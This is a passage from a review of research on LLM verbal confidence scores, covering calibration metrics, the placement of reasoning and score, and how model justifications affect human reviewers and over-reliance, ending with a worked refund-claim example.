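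Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had used the same kind of prompt with Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia questions. Gemma favoured the high classes but used both ends of the scale reasonably often. Its ECE was 0.12 and its AUROC was 0.71. The labels were much the same in both studies, so the difference must come mostly from the model, the questions or the interrupted reasoning. Labelled classes therefore do not always lead to clustering at the top, and adding labels does not reliably prevent it.

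Kumaran and colleagues also found a reason why defining the scale might have limited effect. They took Gemma's internal activity at the line break right after the answer to one question and copied it to the same position in another. Copying from a low-confidence case to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence the model reported, and copying in the other direction raised it, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The confidence scale came after that line break in their prompt, and this kind of model can't use later text when it processes an earlier position. Part of the assessment was therefore formed before the model processed the scale.

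A definition placed after the answer can change which label the model picks, but it can't improve the part of its assessment the model has already formed. This is consistent with a definition shifting the scores without making them rank the answers better. But when the researchers disrupted the answer and then restored the activity at that position, only part of the confidence came back, so the assessment may not all be formed there. In the main experiments, they also told the model not to reason before choosing a class, and a model that reasons first could reassess its answer in light of the definition.

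### The missing comparison

Yang, Tsai and Yamada tested 17 prompts, the most of any study here, on 11 models and ten sets of questions. In some prompts they explained the score at length. In the fullest version, they told the model to consider the difficulty of the task, gaps in its knowledge and other sources of uncertainty, and said the score should ideally match its "empirical accuracy". This is a frequency definition of the score as a whole, but it doesn't define any individual point on the scale.

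The best prompt for small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) simply asked for the "probability that your answer is correct" instead of a "confidence score". More elaborate prompts, such as those with several examples, made their scores worse. Larger models did best with a prompt that combined the probability wording, a longer description, a request for the "best guess" and five examples of answers with scores. With that prompt, their confidence differed from their accuracy by 7 points on average. Their scores separated right from wrong answers only marginally better, and we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from the description.

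The five examples come closest to defining individual points, since each pairs an answer with a score (47, 89, 77, 24 or 8). But Yang and colleagues chose these scores by hand, so the examples show the range of scores but not how often such answers are right. Their smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often copied a score from the examples, and they discarded every reply that did. A definition that names 60 and 80 could likewise lead models to give those scores more often, adding to their existing tendency to choose round numbers.

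When models grade essays or other models' answers, the prompt often describes what each grade requires. Even if such descriptions make grades more consistent, similar ones might not make confidence scores more useful for finding errors, because a grade measures the quality of a text, while a confidence score predicts whether an answer is right.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of defining the points on the scale. Such an experiment would keep the answers and the scale's numbers the same across two versions of the prompt, define the numbers in only one version, and report AUROC as well as ECE. It would also need to test definitions based on frequency, evidence and action separately, because each requires a different judgment.

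Until someone runs that test, the main reason to define the points on the scale is to help the reader. The frequency wording is the best default for a numerical score, because it defines what the number should mean and a team can check whether the scores match that definition. Evidence labels are useful when the answer comes from a document that the reviewer can open. They work better as words than as numbers, at least until the team has counted how often answers with each label are right.

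## Should the model explain itself before or after it gives the score?

Each token that a language model writes depends only on the text before it, so an explanation can change the confidence score only if it comes first. If the model has already written a score such as 90, the explanation will tend to justify that score.

Researchers have had two opposite expectations about explanations that come first. Reasoning might bring out doubts, such as a date that doesn't fit or a plausible rival answer, and so lower the score when the answer is weak. Or it might build a case for the answer, so that the model chooses its number right after several sentences of its own support. (In people, writing a supporting reason made no difference to calibration.)

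### What the score can draw on

A score given before any reasoning and a score given after the answer estimate different things, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out. The early score can only estimate how often the model solves questions like this one. The late score can also take into account how this particular attempt went. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning, $y$ for the answer and $A = 1$ for a right answer, the two are linked by

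$$P(A = 1 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(A = 1 \mid x, z, y)\bigr],$$

where the average runs over the model's possible attempts at the question.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 60 percent of its attempts. The best early score is 60 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.24 and doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose half the attempts end with a check that works out, and 90 percent of those are right. The other half leave a gap in the reasoning, and 30 percent of those are right. Late scores of 90 and 30 still average 60, but the Brier score falls to 0.15 and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.81.

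A real model may misread its own work, so the extra information can hurt its judgment, although it could only help an ideal judge. For example, the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested separated successes from failures better before an attempt than in a plain review of the finished patch.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to give both scores in one reply. They rewarded the early score for matching the share of the model's attempts at the question that were correct, and the late score for matching whether the current attempt was correct. On mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was 52.5 percent lower than with the best method that trains a single score, and its Brier score and AUROC were the best in the comparison. A prompt can also request both scores, but this result shows what they can offer with training and doesn't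 establish how an untrained model would perform.

### Step-by-step prompts before reasoning models

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on GPT-3.5. The model explained its reasoning and gave an answer in one turn, then gave the probability that the answer was correct in a second. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than with a direct request on all three question sets. Because the direct request took only one turn, either the explanation or the extra turn could have caused the increase. A third version, with two turns and no explanation, separates the two changes. All figures are ECE.

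| Request | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and probability in one turn | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Answer, then probability in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Explanation and answer, then probability in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

With the number of turns held equal, the explanation lowered ECE slightly. The second turn made calibration worse, for reasons that are unclear from the experiment. But after temperature scaling, ECE was higher with the explanation than without it on all three sets. Tian and colleagues also tried putting everything in a single turn and putting reasoning only immediately before the probability, and found no noticeable improvement from either.

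Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, proposed a more structured explanation. They worried that a model that reasons while it recalls facts will anchor on the first fact it recalls. Their prompt therefore has the model list the facts it needs, name a source for each, reason about all of them together, and only then answer.

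With GPT-3, the full method lowered the average ECE on two sets of questions from 0.303 with a plain prompt to 0.228. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave 0.296, almost no improvement. But these figures come from token probabilities and the probability of "True", not from stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues left stated confidence out of the main comparison because it had the worst ECE of the three. The test also used only 329 questions, and removing single steps gave no clear pattern: facts alone gave an ECE of 0.264, while facts with sources, which should have been closer to the full method, gave 0.295.

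The prompt also led the model to add remarks such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence" to some of its answers. Answers with such a remark were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the rest. The gap was much smaller with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (60 against 70 percent). These remarks may be a useful warning sign, though part of the gap comes from replies in which the model declined to answer, which were marked wrong. A reviewer would notice those refusals without any score.

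### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to think at length before they answer, and they often try an alternative or revise an earlier step. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. The prompt told every model to solve the question, reason about its confidence, and then choose a confidence class. The reasoning models did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

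Better answers don't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4, its non-reasoning counterpart, yet its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643). Yoon and colleagues also compare Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched on and off, which would be a cleaner test because the model stays the same. But their printed results for the reasoning mode match those of another model, QwQ, in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.

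Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping models at eleven points in their reasoning, from start to end, and collecting the answer and the confidence at each point. In the reasoning models, calibration and discrimination improved fairly steadily as the reasoning went on. The ordinary models mostly showed no trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no reasoning. This may be why step-by-step prompts did so little for GPT-3.5.

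To find out which part of the reasoning matters, they removed one kind of text from what R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written, then asked the same model for its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning the model could use | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage about its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
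| Also without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Also without alternatives and backtracking, but with hedges | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

These results partly support both expectations about reasoning. When the researchers cut the alternatives and backtracking, leaving only an argument for the answer, the model's ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning. The model was much better calibrated when the reasoning included the options it had considered and rejected, though its answer was the same in most cases. AUROC was still higher with the one-sided argument than with no reasoning, so the argument has some value, perhaps because a right answer is easier to argue for than a wrong one.

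Hedges affected how high the scores were more than how the scores ranked the answers. Without hedges, the model scored almost every TriviaQA answer either 95 or 65 and was overconfident, but the answers it scored 95 were mostly right and those it scored 65 were mostly wrong. Recalibration could correct the overconfidence.

Ordinary models can pick up some of the habit from a prompt. Yoon and colleagues gave three of these models three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning before each question. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The other two models' ECE fell by only 0.02 and 0.04, but their AUROC rose by 0.07 and 0.09. This effect is larger than that of most prompts for counter-reasons, although all these models date from 2025 or earlier.

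### When more reasoning doesn't help

These results compare some reasoning with none, so they don't show whether longer reasoning helps more. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue reasoning by adding "Wait," where they would have stopped, calibration did not reliably improve.

Longer reasoning sometimes makes a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" as it reasoned, although 2005 was wrong. The model recalled or invented details that fitted its first guess, and each one made the next more plausible. With more reasoning, the model also left fewer questions unanswered, and so gave more false answers. A factual question gives the model little to check its guess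 against, so further reasoning can easily add more details that fit the guess.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that overconfidence grew as they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger thinking budget. The model read a statement from an IPCC report and guessed which of four labels, from "low" to "very high confidence", the climate scientists had given it. Overconfidence here means that the model overestimated the scientists' certainty, not that it was too sure of its own guess. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7 to 89.3 percent, which Lacombe and colleagues attribute to better access to evidence. However, the label appears in the reports right after each statement, so the model may have found the label itself by searching.

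*Thinking Out Loud* (2025), by contrast, found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. So longer reasoning doesn't always come with higher confidence. But hard questions probably cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that writing more makes a model more cautious.

Questions with several solutions reveal another kind of overconfidence. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every course timetable that satisfied a set of constraints, or every subset of some numbers that added up to a target. They compared each model's confidence with the share of all solutions it had found. For timetables, ECE was above 0.78 in every model that reasoned only briefly. Their long-reasoning counterparts had lower ECE. OpenAI's o4-mini got below 0.10, but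 the open long-reasoning models stayed above 0.56. When the researchers interrupted the long reasoning at various points, models that were stopped later had found more solutions and were less confident.

Some of this overconfidence may arise because the question doesn't make clear whether the score is for finding every solution or for the listed solutions being correct. On the subset problems, Qwen3-8B with long reasoning found only 21 percent of the solutions, but 86 percent of those it listed were right. Its ECE of 0.683 implies an average confidence of about 90, if it was overconfident throughout. That is far too high for having found every solution, but about right for the listed ones being correct. On the timetables, the model was overconfident by either standard, because only 55 percent of its listed solutions were right. A prompt for this kind of task should specify which of the two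 the score refers to.

### Changing the phrases in the reasoning

If text before the score influences it, changing that text should change the score. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* tested this with seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers counted the phrases of one to five words in each model's reasoning and used a regression to find which were linked to high confidence. Then they had the models answer again, once told to avoid the five most strongly linked phrases and once told to use them.

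The researchers mainly measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option after the words "So, the answer is". When they used the model's own rating from 1 to 10 instead, the new weights correlated with the original weights at 0.61 for single words and 0.34 for five-word phrases. The findings about short phrases therefore apply to stated confidence to some extent.

The paper concludes that avoiding the phrases reduced overconfidence and using them increased it. Its results support the first claim better than the second. ECE fell in six of the seven models when they avoided the phrases, but it also fell in five when they used them. The next table shows the five reasoning models. The average confidence in the last three columns is accuracy plus ECE, which is exact only if a model is overconfident in every band.

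| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, avoid | ECE, use | Confidence, plain | Confidence, avoid | Confidence, use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

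In all five, the two opposite instructions seem to have moved average confidence in the same direction. R1 Qwen3's ECE fell because its answers improved. Its accuracy rose from 76 to 83 percent when it avoided the phrases and to 82 percent when it used them. An instruction about wording evidently changes the reasoning as a whole, so these results can't isolate the effect of the phrases.

The instruction to avoid the phrases also told the models that such expressions lead to overconfidence, which is itself a call for caution. Without that remark, Nemotron's ECE fell only to 0.404 instead of 0.334. The cleanest evidence comes from a version without any instruction, in which the researchers made the phrases less probable while the model was writing. ECE fell in several of the five models tested, and accuracy mostly stayed the same. The wording of the reasoning therefore seems to affect confidence,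 but less than the main experiment suggests, and two Llama models didn't follow the pattern.

### Does the justification report what drove the score?

A model may write, "I am 80 percent sure because the report gives the date but not the place." Several experiments give reason to doubt that such a sentence describes how the model arrived at 80.

The closest thing to a justification in Yoon and colleagues' study is the passage in which the model discusses its confidence. This passage came before the score and so could have influenced it, but removing it lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.03. The score depended mostly on the model's earlier reasoning about the question. A justification may therefore contribute little even when it comes before the score.

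Confidence also depends on things a justification is unlikely to mention. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues raised confidence by placing the answer in the model's own turn, and Rodionov and colleagues did so by putting irrelevant text from Shakespeare before the problem. A justification that cites only the evidence for the answer would leave out both influences.

According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence partly reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity right after it answered, before it knew it could withdraw the answer. That activity was more closely related to whether the model later kept its answer than to whether the answer was right. The same was true of stated confidence, even after the researchers controlled for the answer's probability. If a confidence score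 partly reflects the model's readiness to keep its answer, a list of facts supporting the answer doesn't fully explain the score.

Kumaran and colleagues describe two ways a score could arise. It might only reflect the probability with which the model chose its answer, in which case it could hardly reveal that a confidently chosen answer was wrong. Or it might come from a separate evaluation of the answer, which could detect such errors. Their experiments showed that part of the assessment is already computed by the time the answer ends. If the model doesn't reason first, a justification written after the answer explains a judgment that the model has largely made.

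All this evidence is indirect. A direct test would change something known to affect the score, such as the irrelevant text, and count how often the justification mentions it. Until there are good results from such tests on confidence scores, it is safer to treat a justification as a claim about the answer, which a reviewer can check, than as a record of how the model arrived at the score.

### Where to put the analysis, the score and the justification

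Asking for a score before any reasoning takes little compute and suits decisions about the question, such as whether the model should attempt it or pass it to a stronger model or a person. For deciding whether to accept a finished answer, the score should come after an analysis that considers at least one serious alternative, because reasoning that only supports the answer loses most of the gain in calibration.

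The model should give the reader its justification after the score. To inform the score, a justification written first should explore alternative answers and failed checks, but a reviewer wants one or two sentences. A model that keeps it short will probably drop the alternatives first, and those helped most in the experiment by Yoon and colleagues.

A single reply can contain the analysis, answer, score and justification, in that order, and the software can hide the analysis from the reviewer. With a reasoning model, the hidden thinking already serves as the analysis, so the visible reply needs only the other three parts. Their order then matters less, because the model has done most of its thinking before it writes them.

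In a structured reply, the order of the fields determines what the score can draw on. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, the researchers started each field name with a number, as in "3_Confidence", to make sure that the models wrote their judgment and justification before the confidence score. They had switched off extended thinking to save time and money, so the justification was the only reasoning the score could use. In such a system, putting the score before the justification without adding an analysis field would leave the model to choose its number with no written reasoning.

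A justification written after the score tends to defend it, so the prompt should ask for something else, such as the fact on which the answer most depends and where a reviewer can check it, or the most serious doubt that the analysis left open. The model may still pick a fact that had little to do with its score, but the reviewer can check whether the fact is true.

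## What should a short justification tell the reviewer?

A reviewer gets an escalated case because there is reason to doubt the model's answer, so a justification that only defends the answer is little help. It should tell the reviewer what is in doubt, what evidence bears on it and what would settle it, so that they don't have to work this out from the whole file. A persuasive justification may also lead to over-reliance, where the reviewer accepts a wrong answer that they would have caught on their own.

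### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The most detailed test comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

They also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted replies and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence by the agreement among the remaining replies instead of asking the model to state it, so the results don't show that a written score would route cases equally well.

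The model was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. The 475 people Jain and colleagues recruited online, working without help, were right on 75.1 percent individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was more accurate than the model. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the model's verdict for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

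| Who decides | Accuracy, all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy, 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model, with unassisted people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Model, with people who saw search results and quotes on the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The gain from routing is the share of sentences that go to people, multiplied by their advantage over the model on those sentences:

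$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

### Which parts of the model's work helped

To find out what to show people, Jain and colleagues ran ten groups at about the same time, with 72 people in each on average. One group worked without help, and each of the others got a different form of it:

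- One group saw the model's search queries and results, and another saw these plus the quotes the model had selected.
- Six groups saw different combinations of the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Whenever the reasoning appeared, so did the quotes.
- The last group saw a "debate", which consisted of two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45 percent figure was calculated from the others in its row.

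| What people saw | All 280 | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Even if no form of help had any effect, nine comparisons would produce a result this strong about one time in five, so the finding needs replication. People who saw quotes also did significantly better than those who saw the debate (64.9 percent) or the verdict with its confidence, but not significantly better than those who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdict together.

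The evidence of over-reliance is stronger. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped people greatly when the model was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong (p < 0.001). The same happened when the model's confidence was also shown. Showing only the verdict and confidence also lowered accuracy on sentences the model got wrong (p = 0.042), even though its confidence on all of them was 62 percent or less. The verdict alone caused a smaller drop that wasn't significant. All these groups had read warnings that the model could be mistaken.

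Jain and colleagues point out that the model's reasoning is more likely to be wrong on the sentences where its confidence is lowest. The quotes can still be true and relevant when the model's conclusion is wrong, and a person who sees only the quotes has to reach their own conclusion. Search results without selected quotes made almost no difference (68.7 percent), so the model's selection seems to have been useful.

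Some loss on the model's errors is to be expected, because anyone who gives weight to a verdict will sometimes follow a wrong one. Whether they should follow it depends on who tends to be right when the two disagree. The figures for people without help give an estimate:

$$\frac{0.395 \times 0.615}{0.395 \times 0.615 + 0.605 \times 0.287} \approx 0.58$$

The numerator is the share of sentences on which the model is wrong and the person is right. The second term in the denominator is the share on which the model is right and the person is wrong. When the two disagree, the person is right about 58 percent of the time, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about the case should keep their own answer. They should switch to the model's answer only when they are much less sure than usual.

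### Practice, pay and time

The best result, 91.3 percent, comes from a follow-up in which 264 people saw search results and quotes. Anyone from the earlier experiments could take part, so many of them had practised. Unassisted people scored 89.3 percent in the first round, when they had less experience, so practice may account for part of the two-point difference. The 6-point gain on the uncertain sentences, from 67.3 to 73.3 percent, is the fairer estimate because the groups worked at about the same time.

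In a later round, the benefit of the quotes disappeared. People without help had improved to 74.1 percent accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and routing those sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3 percent. With search results and quotes, overall accuracy was 90.5 percent, not a significant difference. The full output with reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered individual accuracy on these sentences to 70.0 percent (p = 0.004). A team that tests justifications on new reviewers should therefore repeat the test once those reviewers have experience.

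Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80 percent of their ratings right. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the reasoning and verdict. It seemed to make people without help more careful with the sentences the model got wrong, and their accuracy on those sentences rose from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. The advantage of seeing quotes shrank to 3.5 points with the bonus and was no longer significant.

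Every form of help made people slower. Those who saw only search results took the longest, and those who saw quotes also took much longer than people without help, perhaps because they opened the linked pages. A justification that gives reviewers something to check may therefore take more of their time.

### Length and trust

A longer explanation could help a reader notice when an answer is wrong, or it could just make the answer look better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

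With ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. The explanations evidently conveyed little of the models' internal information about likely errors.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version had about 9 words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The longer the explanation, the more people trusted it. But longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version.

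As intended, people gave the lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure" and the highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's token probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation, because no participant saw only matched phrases.

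Matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants agreed with the model in 82 percent of their responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right 39 percent of the time. They had learned when to doubt the model but did not know enough to correct it. A reviewer of an escalated case already knows that the answer is doubtful, so they need help finding the right answer more than another phrase about uncertainty.

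Longer explanations can also change more decisions without improving them. In *The explanation makes sense* (Wang, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged whether news excerpts leaned left, centre or right. After each judgment, they saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and could change their answer. One group got a single sentence of about 25 words, and the other got three bullet points totalling about 54 words. Each group made 186 decisions.

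| Change after seeing the model's label | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 5 | 14 |
| Right to wrong | 5 | 14 |
| One wrong answer to another | 4 | 9 |
| All changes | 14 (7.5%) | 37 (19.9%) |

The detailed explanations led participants to change almost three times as many answers, but in both groups the number of corrections equaled the number of new errors. The model was right only 49 percent of the time, about as often as the participants (47 percent), so its advice was of little use on average. Participants' confidence also rose by about half a point on a 7-point scale, and by the same amount whether the model was right or wrong.

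This experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of length, for two reasons. In the prompt for the detailed version, Wang and colleagues also told the model to focus on the strongest and most obvious indicators, so the content changed along with the length. They also used the publisher's label as the correct answer instead of labeling each article individually, so some of the answers they counted as errors may have been reasonable.

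A neutral tone doesn't prevent the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

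None of the explanations improved accuracy over the prediction alone. People followed the model significantly more often with the neutral explanation, while the extremely persuasive one had less effect, perhaps because it was too exaggerated to convince. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues also found that people took longer to decide after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the text was complete. The explanations covered facts already in the table, so they gave people little new to check.

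### Advice in real review work

These experiments mostly used people without special expertise. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to accept or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, the proposals were entries in a global health equity challenge, and the recommendations came from GPT-4.

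Screeners who received AI advice were 19 percent more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when the recommendation was to reject a proposal. Screeners who saw a rationale followed the advice more than those who saw only the recommendation, but their decisions were no better. Lane and colleagues suggest that people treated a coherent story as a sign of a good recommendation.

A later version of the paper, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is less favourable to rationales. It reports that recommendations without a rationale improved decisions compared with working alone, while recommendations with one did not. In the 2025 version, both kinds of advice beat unaided screening. According to Wright, the rationales made evaluators less likely to overrule bad advice, and evaluators turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have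 advanced. The experiment judged decisions against the panel's opinion, so it doesn't show which proposals would have succeeded.

A model can also help reviewers without arguing for a decision. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025) proposed five ways to combine a model with people who review comments for hate speech, harassment and similar content. Three of these are showing the reviewer important context, filtering out harmless comments before they reach a person, and flagging possible mistakes in the person's rating. The model agreed with human verdicts on 90 percent of 50,000 comments.

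In a pilot on a real review queue, precision and recall for harmful content rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful comments that get flagged. Thomas and colleagues also report a 41.5 percent improvement in the use of reviewers' capacity. These gains come from the whole approach, so we can't tell how much the added context contributed. But they show that a model can improve a real review process when it does more than recommend a decision.

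### Whether to show the verdict

Hiding the model's verdict withholds information that reviewers may be wrong to ignore. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, make the strongest case for showing it. They had people judge statements true or false and showed them GPT-4o's assessment as a calibrated probability. When people had to decide every case, seeing these probabilities made them significantly more accurate than working without help. They still gave the model too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

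The argument for full disclosure rests on a function $V(x)$, the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing an assessment of $x$. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this function and found that it was convex, which means it curves upwards. Suppose half the cases have an assessment of 0.5 and half have 0.7. The designer could show each person the exact number, or could show 0.6 for all of them. Convexity implies that

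$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(0.7) \ge V(0.6),$$

so the exact numbers lead to at least as many correct decisions as the vaguer one. Exact numbers also made people put in less effort, but this effect was too weak to reverse the result.

However, when the model decided the confident cases and people decided only the uncertain ones, the benefit of showing them the model's assessment almost vanished, with no significant difference in accuracy. An assessment near 50 percent adds little to what a person already thinks.

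This result and the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found may both be right. Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues saw only a probability, and "55 percent likely to be true" gives a reader little reason to favor either answer. Participants in the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues saw a verdict of accurate or inaccurate, often with reasons for it. No experiment has compared the two formats on the same uncertain cases.

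It is therefore safer to leave the verdict out of the justification for escalated cases, at least when reviewers are more accurate than the model on them. If the model is still more accurate, hiding its verdict could cause more errors than it prevents. Reviewers may also need the verdict for other purposes, such as learning where the model goes wrong, so the software can show it after they record their own decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but participants in the news experiment also decided first, and the model's advice still led some of them to abandon a right answer.

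The case for involving people at all changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in their task, far fewer statements would go to people, and the result would be only negligibly better than letting the model decide everything. A reviewer is most useful when they have something the model lacks, such as access to other records or the authority to interpret a rule.

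### A refund claim with an unclear clause

Suppose a shop's returns policy has this sentence in section 4: "We refund opened items within 30 days if they are unused." A customer opened a pair of headphones, wore them for ten minutes, found them uncomfortable and asked for a refund on day 12. The model recommends refusing the refund with a confidence of 60, and the system escalates the case. A poor justification might read:

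> The customer is not entitled to a refund, because the policy covers only unused items and the customer admits to wearing the headphones. The policy is clear on this point, and discomfort is not a defect.

Every fact in it is correct, but it treats the one doubtful point as settled. A reviewer in a hurry could easily agree, because wearing headphones does sound like using them. The remark about defects is true but irrelevant, since the customer isn't claiming one. The text also gives no hint of why the score was only 60. A more useful justification would be:

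> Section 4 allows refunds on opened items "if they are unused", but I found no definition that settles whether a ten-minute trial counts as use. The claim is within the 30-day limit, so the decision depends on this point. The returns team's guidance or past decisions on headphones could settle it.

The reviewer now knows which word to look at, which condition the claim already meets and whom to ask. They can check the quote and the date in less than a minute. They still make the decision, and the shop may well want a person to do that, because the decision will affect how staff treat similar claims.

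The useful version could still mislead. Suppose section 7 lets customers "try products as they would in a store". The quote from section 4 would be accurate, but the justification would omit the most important passage. Software can check that the quoted words appear in the policy, much as the Google DeepMind system checked its web quotes, but that doesn't establish that the model found every relevant clause. The reviewer therefore needs a link to the whole policy as well as the quote, and should treat "I found no definition" as less reliable than the quote.

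If the doubt is about a fact rather than a rule, the model should name the missing record in its justification. For instance, if the 30 days run from delivery and the delivery date is unknown, "the courier's tracking page would show whether the claim is in time" is more useful than another sentence about the policy. The prompt should also allow the model to report that it has no specific doubt. Otherwise it may invent an ambiguity, just as a model required to give a counter-reason may invent an objection.

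The instruction can be short: "In at most two sentences, quote the passage or state the fact the decision depends on, say what it leaves uncertain, and name the information that would resolve the uncertainty. Do not argue for your answer." Even if the model follows this instruction, its justification may not describe what produced its score, so the reviewer should use the justification as a guide to the evidence.

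### Tested and untested advice

The advice to quote evidence rests mainly on the study by Jain and colleagues. Quotes helped people who were fairly new to the task, but the benefit disappeared once they had practised. Participants saw a numbered list of quotes with links, along with the search results. A two-sentence justification has room for perhaps one short quote, and nobody has tested whether that would still help.

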